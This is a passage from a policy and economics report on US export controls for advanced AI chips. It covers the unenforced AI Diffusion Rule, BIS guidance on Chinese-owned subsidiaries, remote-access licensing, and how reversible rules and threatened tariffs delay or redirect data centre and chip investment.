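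BIS sorts advanced chips into a more powerful ".a" class and a less powerful ".b" class, and only the licence requirement for the ".a" class had moved. If the broad reading was right, the Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones. A careful lawyer would have doubted that Commerce intended this.

No control on model weights existed before the AI Diffusion Rule, so a developer that stopped following the rule's control on them could not breach an older duty by mistake.

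### What advisers told exporters

Industry representatives raised the problem within a month. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* reports on a June 2025 meeting of one of BIS's technical advisory committees. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said she would advise clients "to comply with the rules as they are published". She did not want to tell them that a notice on a website let them ignore a rule in the Federal Register. Senior officials had promised tougher penalties, and BIS had considered extending the time limit for some cases.

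Following that advice would have been costly. The company would have needed a licence, or one of the rule's exceptions, to sell advanced chips even to a customer with no Chinese connection, while its competitors relied on the announcement and shipped. Laird's clients were mostly smaller firms, which have less money for trade lawyers and would have found it harder to judge how much of the text they could safely ignore.

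Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, told the same meeting that some members did not know whether BIS's chip rules of October 2022 and 2023 were "still applicable". The headquarters duty came from the 2023 rules. Some companies had also heard they could still use the AI Diffusion Rule's new licence exceptions, although Commerce had announced it was rescinding the rule. An official from BIS's regulatory policy division said at the meeting that answers to some frequently asked questions were coming. BIS therefore had warning of the uncertainty almost a year before it clarified the headquarters duty.

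### The replacement draft

A BIS rule published on 15 January 2026 gave exporters who read it closely indirect evidence that BIS thought the headquarters duty still applied (Federal Register, 2026). The rule relaxed BIS's policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by allowing case-by-case review for applicants who met certain conditions. But it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers located outside China, meaning that BIS would normally refuse their suppliers a licence. That presumption makes sense only if such sales need a licence.

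BIS came closest to publishing a formal replacement when it sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. It withdrew the draft about two weeks later. On 6 March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft Commerce regulations that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. It added that officials might change the plan substantially or shelve it.

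Bloomberg's draft may have been the one under review. If so, the replacement would have kept the worldwide licence requirement, the feature of the AI Diffusion Rule that affected the most exporters. Companies that had assumed for ten months that a lighter rule was coming now had to consider a stricter one.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On a Sunday, BIS finally answered the question about the older duty. An unsigned paper about Chinese purchases, written two days earlier and then circulated in Washington, warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin. Earlier that month, GAO had concluded that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

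*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) confirmed that the agency was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS reasoned that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its policy of not enforcing the rule's new requirements did not affect it. The policy protected exporters only when the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

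An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company. BIS had already sent Nvidia a letter imposing a licence requirement, so Nvidia could not ship the chips, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so it would not have settled the question for the server makers and distributors that resell Nvidia's chips.

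BIS gave exporters no transition period. Ling Gen, a pseudonymous Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times, wrote that the guidance left unclear what should happen to chips already at sea and to orders signed but not yet shipped. He said suppliers had started to hold back, and he expected some data centres to switch to the H200, which he believed the restrictions did not cover. He was probably wrong about the H200, because in January BIS had kept its presumption of denial for overseas Chinese buyers of such chips.

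Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and security, thought BIS had left a second gap open because its non-enforcement policy also released TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, from extra checks on whether an order came from a Chinese front company. TSMC declined to comment. BIS tightened those checks in November 2026.

### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

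Many articles on the guidance repeated an estimate that Chinese subsidiaries had obtained "hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips. The estimate came from a single chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge", whom Freifeld and Potkin cited but did not name. They wrote that the number of chips was unclear, and they did not explain how the source had reached the estimate.

An earlier version of the story, which NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) carried on the day of the guidance, had no estimate at all. The figure then looked firmer as other outlets repeated it:

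- The South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* used nearly the same words as Reuters.
- Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) credited the estimate to the South China Morning Post, as if that newspaper had found the source.
- Asia Times credited it to Reuters but referred to "industry estimates", in the plural.

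These four articles therefore count as one piece of evidence. The source may be well informed, but nobody outside Reuters can check the figure, and its range is vague. At an assumed price of $35,000 a chip, 200,000 chips would cost $7 billion and 900,000 would cost $31.5 billion.

Tom's Hardware suggested that the purchases might explain a reported 366 percent jump in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. They might explain part of it, but American and Malaysian companies were also buying chips for data centres there, and total shipments do not show who owned the buyers. McGuire thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought the chips at scale but gave no number.

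Some sales probably took place. BIS had received questions about this kind of transaction, and officials were worried enough to publish guidance on a Sunday. The size of the trade is unknown, as is the share that sellers would have refused if BIS had stated its position in 2025.

### Lawful sales or breaches

People who agreed that the sales happened disagreed about whether they were legal. McGuire wrote that BIS might inadvertently have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips "all legally and without a license". The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that administration officials had the same worry. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times also thought the subsidiaries had fully complied with the rules as they stood.

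A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". If that is right, every unlicensed sale of this kind was a breach. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim blamed the administration for failing to apply existing rules.

BIS has the better legal argument. Section 742.6 still required a licence while the rule was dormant, and a promise not to enforce a requirement does not normally repeal it. So even on the broad reading, an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary was unlawful, and the seller was relying on nobody enforcing the requirement. The May 2025 guidance documents and the January 2026 rule also suggested that BIS had not abandoned its controls on Chinese-owned buyers.

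BIS described its non-enforcement policy more narrowly in 2026 than lawyers had understood it in 2025. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS wrote that it had declined to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". Thompson Hine and Mondaq had both described an instruction not to enforce the rule, with no exception for the parts that came from older law. An exporter could fairly point out that BIS added the distinction a year later, after industry representatives had asked about it in public.

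This argument would probably do more to reduce a penalty than to prevent one. The confusion would make it hard to show that a seller broke the law willfully, which US export law requires in criminal cases but not in civil ones. A seller that had asked BIS for advice, or recorded why it thought it needed no licence, would be in a much stronger position than one that never checked who owned its customer.

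At the end of the guidance, BIS pointed to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, under which a company that reports its own violation can expect more lenient treatment. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* took this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement and advised companies to review recent sales. Rosenbaum and Levitt warned exporters not to treat the policy as a "blanket safe harbor".

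A seller that found a doubtful sale could disclose it, but doing so would largely give up the argument that the 2023 duty had been suspended. Otherwise, it would have to wait out the five-year limitation period and hope that neither BIS nor a competitor found the records.

### Chips already in data centres

If the sales were illegal, the data centres holding the chips also faced legal risk, because General Prohibition 10 bars people from using or servicing goods they know were exported illegally. Strict enforcement could have forced a data centre in Malaysia to switch off thousands of chips and prevented the manufacturer from repairing them.

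BIS avoided this by promising that, "until further notice", the guidance would not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips. It did not define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt noted. It also did not mention the companies that had sold the chips or the banks that had financed them.

According to Asia Times, this relief also spared chip suppliers possible liability and compensation claims. It certainly made disputes less urgent, since customers could keep running the machines they had paid for. But BIS had addressed the confusion over one open-ended promise by making another. The relief applied "until further notice", so an operator deciding whether to sign a five-year maintenance contract had to guess how long it would last.

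### The rule of November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed dormant until 19 November 2026, when BIS published an interim final rule that removed most of it. BIS (2026) said the new rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation. A week earlier, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power.

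The worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights are gone, along with several of the exceptions that had made the system workable. Gayed overstates the change by calling it a rescission of the entire rule, because BIS kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing. According to Morrison Foerster, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also remains in force. Under that provision, chips made abroad with American technology fall under US export law wherever they are shipped. Without it, BIS would have much less control over a chip sent from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

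The new rule restores the older licence requirements for countries that BIS considers risky and extends them to five more: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Gayed sees this as an advantage for American cloud companies over foreign competitors. An American company building in Malaysia can get chips without waiting for a licence, while a local company has to apply for one.

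BIS handled the change more carefully than it had in May 2025. It specified which provisions it was removing, gave the public 60 days to comment and allowed some shipments already on their way to continue for 30 days.

### Remote rental and the 90-day deadline

The most contested part of the new rule concerns companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. A Chinese company, for example, can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

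Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. BIS adds together data centres that operate as one network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

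The licence requirement applies to supplying the chips rather than renting them out, so it does not completely reverse the 2009 opinion. But if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats that change of use as a transfer that needs a licence.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The comment period closes on 19 January, so an operator that objects to the rule may have to apply for a licence before BIS has responded.

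BIS also made statements in the rule about the legal status of data centres that had served these customers before November. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable" and suggests that companies consider raising concerns with the agency. An operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which it had good reason to trust and which would make it hard for BIS to argue that ordinary rental had always needed a licence. The opinions are also a better defence than non-enforcement, because BIS had said that the conduct was outside its regulations.

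Congress's actions also help the operators. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in the agency's authority. BIS issued its November rule before the bill had become law. If a court agreed that the gap existed, the new licence requirement would be open to challenge, and claims about earlier rentals would be even weaker.

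Operators face more legal risk if they did more than rent out chips. An operator that helped a Chinese company buy chips through a front company, or sent some of the chips on to China, would have broken export rules that applied regardless of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What the dormancy caused

Chinese users gain access to American chips in Southeast Asia by several routes, though public discussion often attributes all such use to the loophole. The table separates the main routes, using Malaysia as the example.

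| Route | Before 2025 | If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule | During the dormancy | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale to a Malaysian company | No licence | Licence or exception | Licence required but not enforced | Licence |
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary | Licence | Licence | Licence required; many exporters unsure until 31 May 2026 | Licence |
| Renting chips to a Chinese company online | No licence | No licence for the rental, but fewer chips to rent | No licence | Suppliers need a licence above the threshold |
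| Smuggling chips on to China | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

Leaving the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced clearly affected the first route as Commerce intended, because Malaysian companies could keep buying chips much as they had before 2025. For subsidiaries, enforcing the rule would have added little to the 2023 duty, so the harm came from doubt about whether that duty still applied. Commerce could have avoided that doubt while leaving the rest of the rule dormant.

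Chinese customers could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia remotely before the AI Diffusion Rule, and this would have stayed lawful under it, so the rule's dormancy did not create the practice. But enforcement would have limited the supply of chips in Malaysia, leaving Chinese customers with fewer to rent. The national cap was worth about 50,000 H100 chips over three years, and the extra chips for authorised data centres came with conditions. The size of the reduction depends on how many licences BIS would have granted, which we cannot know.

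The Megaspeed case shows how easily these routes are confused. According to Asia Times, the company had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a Malaysian subsidiary and appeared to be serving Chinese clients remotely. Investigators were also examining whether some chips had gone on to China. Most of the case probably has little to do with the dormancy, although it is often mentioned alongside the loophole. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in June 2025, a month after the announcement, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by Commerce and the Justice Department. Any direct sales by Nvidia could have overlapped with the dormancy by only a few weeks.

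### Whether Commerce chose the right method

The strongest reason for the May 2025 announcement was that exporters were two days from having to follow a worldwide licensing system that Commerce had decided to abandon. A full replacement would have taken months, and BIS still had not finished one by the following spring. Without quick relief, companies would have had to apply for licences under a system that might end before BIS answered them, and allied governments would have faced caps that the administration itself considered a diplomatic mistake.

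The main objection is to how Commerce suspended enforcement. McGuire argued that BIS had stopped enforcing regulations without making clear which ones, and companies that stood to gain from the suspension had made the same complaint. Laird said, "Either fix it or don't," and Woolf said that the lack of a formal rule was causing "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty".

BIS could have published a short interim final rule postponing the compliance date. The exemption for military and foreign affairs functions would probably have allowed it to skip the proposal stage. BIS did something similar in November 2025, when it suspended the Affiliates Rule through a published document that gave an end date. A postponement would have given exporters the same relief as non-enforcement and made clear that they were not breaking the law.

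But a published rule might not have solved the problem of Chinese subsidiaries. If BIS had hurriedly suspended the whole of § 742.6's worldwide requirement, it could have suspended the 2023 duty with it, and the sales would have been lawful. Exporters needed a statement that they still had to obtain licences for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. Commerce could have included one in its press release on 13 May 2025.

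## How reversible rules delay or redirect investment

An exporter unsure about the AI Diffusion Rule could hold back one shipment and sell the chips to another customer. A company that builds a data centre can't reverse its decision as cheaply, because it won't recover most of what it spent on the building and power connection if a new rule cuts off its chips or its customers. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, and in their models a rule can hold back investment merely because it might change.

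### The option value of waiting

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why a company should not make an investment it cannot undo just because the project's expected value is higher than its cost. A company that could build this year could usually build next year instead, when it will know more, and building now gives up that choice. The project should therefore earn enough to cover both its cost and the option value of waiting, which is what the company gains by delaying until it knows more.

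Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. It will be worth $140 million if the government leaves chip exports alone and $70 million if it restricts them. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know which has happened in a year. If it waits, it builds only if there is no rule, and it discounts the later profit at 10 percent. In millions of dollars, the average gains are:

- Building now: ½ × 140 + ½ × 70 − 100 = 5
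- Waiting a year: ½ × (140 − 100) ÷ 1.10 ≈ 18.2

Waiting is worth about $13 million more than building now. A company that waits avoids an even chance of losing $30 million, which is worth $15 million, but it receives its profit a year late, which costs it $1.8 million. The simple test favours building because it compares the expected gain of $5 million only with getting nothing.

Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that only the possibility of bad news makes delay worthwhile. If the data centre's value without a rule rises from $140 million to $160 million, the advantage of waiting shrinks from $13.2 million to $12.3 million, because there is more profit to postpone. If its value under the rule instead falls from $70 million to $50 million, the advantage grows from $13.2 million to $23.2 million. If the data centre would be worth at least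 $100 million even under the rule, the company could never regret building it, so it would have no reason to wait.

In the summer of 2025, the chance that BIS would revive the AI Diffusion Rule or write a stricter replacement was therefore a reason for an operator in Southeast Asia to delay, while the chance of a lighter replacement was not. With the original figures, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a rule is above about 11 percent.

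### When delay costs too much

The example assumes that the opportunity will still be there in a year. AI companies can rarely count on that, because rivals compete for the same customers, land and grid connections. The table shows what happens if a company loses part of its gain to rivals by waiting.

| Share of the gain lost by waiting | Average gain from waiting | Average gain from building now | Better choice |
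| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $18.2 million | $5 million | Wait |
| 50% | $9.1 million | $5 million | Wait |
| 72.5% | $5 million | $5 million | Equal |
| 90% | $1.8 million | $5 million | Build |

The break-even share is lower if the company can recover some of its spending. If reselling its chips after a rule came in limited its loss to $10 million, building now would gain $15 million on average. Building now would then be the better choice if waiting meant losing more than about 18 percent of the gain to rivals.

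This helps explain why AI spending has grown so fast under unsettled rules. Nvidia, whose chips fill most AI data centres, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These figures fit the model's prediction for when delay is expensive, but they are weak evidence of the rules' effect. Many of Nvidia's customers build in the United States, where export controls don't restrict them, and nobody knows how fast spending would have grown under settled rules.

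Waiting is worth less the longer a company expects to wait to learn whether a rule will be enforced, and Commerce set no end date for its non-enforcement policy. If rivals take a quarter of the remaining gain each year, waiting is worth $13.6 million when the answer comes after one year and $4.3 million when it comes after four. A company that expects a rule to stay dormant for years may therefore build despite the risk, but it might wait if the suspension ends in twelve months.

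### Good news that can be reversed

In the example, the answer is also permanent once it comes, which is unrealistic for chip controls. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS made its November 2026 rule on remote access public only three days before it took effect. A data centre needs many years of customers to pay for itself, so its owner can expect several such changes.

Suppose that if no rule arrives within a year, there is still a one-in-four chance that one will arrive later and cut the data centre's value to $70 million. Building now then loses $3.75 million on average. Waiting gains about $10.2 million on average, down from $18.2 million, because a rule may still arrive after the company has waited and built.

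Suppose the company has a third choice, which is to build in a country where the rule doesn't apply and make a certain profit of $10 million. If good news were permanent and rivals couldn't take any of the gain, the company would prefer to wait. If good news can be reversed, waiting is only slightly better than building abroad, and the company would build abroad if it expected to lose just over 2 percent of the gain to rivals. Reversible rules may therefore move projects more often than they postpone them. Global spending would then look healthy, and the effect would be visible only in where the new sites were built.

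### What studies of other industries found

These predictions are hard to test because uncertainty rises in bad times. In a recession, customers buy less and governments argue more about taxes and regulation, so investment can fall while uncertainty rises even if neither causes the other. The best-known studies use data on the whole economy, where this problem is worst. Later studies have mostly looked for a single policy that left some firms more uncertain than others.

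Baker, Bloom and Davis introduced the standard measure of policy uncertainty in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). Their index counts articles in ten leading American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy word such as "regulation" or "White House". A rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was followed by a fall of about 6 percent in investment and 0.35 percent in employment. To separate the effect of uncertainty from that of recession, they compared firms that earn different shares of their revenue from the government. When the index rose, firms that earned a larger share from the government reduced investment more. An ordinary recession would not obviously produce that pattern, but fear of budget cuts might, and that fear can lead firms to hold back even if they see no value in waiting for more information.

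In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), Gulen and Ion compared the policy uncertainty index with the accounts of listed American companies. When the index doubled, the average company's investment rate fell by about 9 percent. To test whether a weak economy explained the fall, they used data from Canada, whose economy rises and falls with that of the United States but which has its own government. They removed the part of the American index that moved with Canadian conditions, and the relationship with investment remained. Investment also fell more in companies whose assets are hard to resell, as the theory predicts. This result is less convincing than the Canadian test because bad times could hurt those companies more anyway.

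Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet that demand can lose money if the state later drops the requirement. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) found that these requirements led to significantly less new investment in states that had previously passed and then repealed laws opening their electricity markets to competition than in states without such a reversal. A national recession can't explain a difference between states in the same years, but the states that repealed their laws may have been worse places to build for other reasons, such as a recent power crisis.

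The earlier reversals concerned a different policy, yet they seem to have made investors trust the new one less. If chip policy works the same way, Commerce's handling of the AI Diffusion Rule could make companies less willing to invest based on any later promise, including promises of easier licences.

The closest parallel to a dormant rule is the Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, which limited pollution from power plants in the eastern United States. An appeals court struck it down in July 2008, then reinstated it that December until the Environmental Protection Agency could write a replacement. In *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Dorsey compared plants that faced more uncertainty because of the litigation with plants that faced less. The plants facing more uncertainty invested less in pollution-control equipment and polluted more. Both groups went through the same recession, so this comparison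 separates the effect of legal uncertainty from that of the recession much better than a national index can.

Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang studied a later rule in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (2025). The federal Mercury and Air Toxics Standards required coal plants to install expensive controls or close. Opponents challenged the standards in court for years, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered their cost before deciding to regulate, though the standards stayed in force. The economists inferred owners' beliefs from their actions, since an owner certain of enforcement would have installed the controls or closed the plant sooner than one who expected the standards to fail. They compared these owners with those in states that already had similar rules, where enforcement was not in doubt. At the lowest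 point, owners acted as if the chance of enforcement were about 43 percent. The economists estimated that resolving the uncertainty early would have raised owners' profits by more than $1 billion. That figure depends on a detailed model of the electricity market, so it is less certain than the finding that owners had serious doubts.

Comparing data centres with coal plants is useful because both are large, fixed and expensive. But an AI company that postpones a data centre might lose customers to a faster competitor, which rarely happens to a utility that postpones a filter. Data centre operators will therefore probably delay less than utilities did when equally unsure about the rules, and a company that can choose between countries has more reason to move.

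### The H20 and Chinese demand

Nvidia designed the H20 chip mainly for China, keeping its performance within the US limits of the time. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to ship the chip there. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report from that week, said it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences.

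Nvidia's (2025) May results show how much a sudden rule change can cost a company that has already spent its money. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, roughly 15 percent of what its total revenue would otherwise have been. The loss would have been much smaller if customers in other markets had wanted the chip.

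The government changed course within months. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter ending in July, although it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer elsewhere. Its total H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

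In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS eased its licensing policy to match in January, with conditions on security, testing and production, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The same week, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a few advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X, Supply Chain Dive reported. The tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). This gave the government a way to collect its share on chips shipped to China through the United States.

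Neither offer brought the business back. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data centre computing products in China. It still raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

The option value of waiting helps explain why Chinese demand did not return with the licences. A Chinese cloud company that wants to use domestic chips, such as Huawei's, has to adapt its software and retrain its engineers, and it can't recover that cost by switching back. Before April 2025 it could reasonably put this off. The H20 decision showed that American supply could stop in a day, which is the kind of bad news central to Bernanke's model. Washington could also withdraw its later offer, so the company had little reason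 to abandon the work it had done.

Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips in 2025, which would have reduced Nvidia's sales even if American policy had been stable. The American reversals pushed buyers in the same direction, so sales figures can't separate the two effects. Some Chinese companies still sought American technology through subsidiaries and rented data centres abroad, so the restrictions seem to have sent part of China's demand to domestic suppliers and part to foreign data centres. There is little sign that the restrictions delayed Nvidia's own spending. On the day it learned the licence requirement was indefinite, Nvidia announced plans to build AI servers worth up to $500 billion in the United States.

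### A Chinese licence and an American factory

A restriction on one plant can also stop investment in another country, as the South Korean memory maker SK hynix found. Its plant in Dalian, China, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and data centres. The plant could receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licences because it was in BIS's validated end-user programme, but BIS removed it and two other Korean-owned plants in China at the end of 2025.

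Solidigm, an SK hynix subsidiary, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. SK hynix wanted to expand its plant in Dalian, China, and use revenue from NAND sales to help pay for the New York plants, but it could not get export licences for the extra equipment. Solidigm has now scrapped the New York plants, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). If the lack of licences was the reason, a control aimed at China's chip industry deprived the United States of one of its largest planned chip investments.

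They may not have been the only reason. SK hynix had put Solidigm's planned American stock market listing on hold in October, citing market volatility, and a company that can't raise money from investors may drop a $45 billion project regardless of what happens in Dalian. The case still shows an effect that a count of blocked exports would leave out. The government had neither granted the licences nor refused them outright, and Solidigm could not plan two factories without knowing when it would get an answer.

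### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule changed status three times in just over thirteen months. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and its restrictions used to apply only to the companies named on it. The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended them to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. It was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. About six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year.

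Miller & Chevalier called the suspension a "valuable window" in which exporters could check who owned their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November 2026. The document appeared in the Federal Register on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end, and extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for choosing that date and said that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the US and Chinese governments.

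Exporters that had prepared for November got four days' notice that they had two more months. They can still use their ownership records whenever the rule returns, and many need such records anyway for Treasury sanctions, which also apply a 50 percent test. Preparing early makes sense when it costs little and remains useful. In the data centre example, by contrast, a company that acts early risks most of its money.

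For the same reason, the rule has probably delayed little construction. It is more likely to have affected contracts. A supplier can lawfully ship to a listed company's subsidiary this month, if no other restriction applies, but cannot safely promise to keep shipping next year. The subsidiary therefore has a reason to stock up on American parts before January and to look for a supplier that BIS can't cut off. Trade statistics are unlikely to show how many subsidiaries have done this, because they don't record who owns the buyer.

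### Chip tariffs announced before they are set

A threatened tariff affects timing differently from a threatened export control. Suppose a company needs imported servers that cost $100 million today and would cost $125 million under a tariff. If there is an even chance of the tariff within a year, waiting adds $12.5 million to the expected price, so the company should buy early. Uncertainty still discourages investment in a US chip factory whose profits depend on the tariff, because the tariff might never come or might not last.

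The Trump administration has threatened broad tariffs on chips since early 2025. In April 2025 it opened an investigation under Section 232, a law that lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. In August the President spoke of a tariff of about 100 percent for companies that were not building in the United States. The first tariff, in January 2026, was far narrower. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) sets a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and some products that contain them, and exempts imports for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses.

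The same proclamation left open whether broader tariffs would follow. Commerce had recommended imposing them at a "significant" rate in a second phase, once trade negotiations ended, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The President said only that he might consider it. He also told the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data centre chips by 1 July 2026, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff.

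By late August Commerce had not published that report, and Stan (2026) wrote in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that every operator planning American capacity was relying on an assumption. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units had entered the country in the first half of the year, largely free of the tariff. Some buyers may have hurried to import before the exemption ended, but ordinary demand for AI servers was rising so quickly that we can't tell from the total how many did.

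Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that ending the exemption would cause companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned data centre capacity. The group's members include companies that would pay the tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The estimate also assumes the tariff takes effect. The threat of a tariff probably has a smaller effect, and could even have the opposite one if companies bring purchases forward.

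The threats have continued without a final rate. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was still working on a "targeted" policy that would exempt companies producing in the United States (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans* (Wang, 2026) reports that South Korea and the United States were discussing chip investments that month as part of wider negotiations, which tied the tariff more closely to Samsung's and SK hynix's decisions about where to build. In early December the President warned companies without American factories of tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry.

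Lee also describes a separate American proposal for duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products, which included criticism of the country's dominance in memory chips. The chips would be exempt from those duties because, as 안 (2026) explained in South Korea's Electronic Times, the proposal excludes products already covered by Section 232. So even a company that followed the announcements closely could easily have misjudged which of them affected it.

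US trade with China provides good evidence that a tariff can discourage investment without ever taking effect. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the US President had to renew its normal tariff status every year, and Congress could vote to overturn the decision. Congress never did, but if the status had lapsed, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from about 4 percent to 31 percent. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), Handley and Limão estimated that removing this threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. They compared products by how much their tariffs would have risen, which helps separate the effect of the threat from China's general economic boom. Exporters had apparently been reluctant to invest in entering a market where tariffs could rise so sharply.

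The chip tariffs are meant to use the same fear to bring factories to the United States. TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona in March 2025, after the President had begun threatening chip tariffs, and broke ground on an expansion there in December 2026. SK hynix started building a $4 billion plant in Indiana in August 2026 to package memory for AI chips. The threats may have made these projects larger or faster, but they did not start them. TSMC first chose Arizona in 2020, and SK hynix announced its Indiana plant in April 2024, before the President's second term.

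SK hynix expects to begin mass production in Indiana in the second half of 2029, several months after the President leaves office. A tariff he sets now would protect the plant's sales only if his successor kept it.

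## How firms respond to rules that are proposed but never finished

Chip makers choosing factory sites are considering a tariff that the President has threatened but not set. Companies in other industries face similar choices whenever an agency proposes a rule, because they can prepare for it or resist it long before they know whether it will become law. In *Follow the Pipeline*, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2023) counted about 41,000 rules that US federal agencies had proposed since 1995. Only two-thirds became final, which took two years on average.

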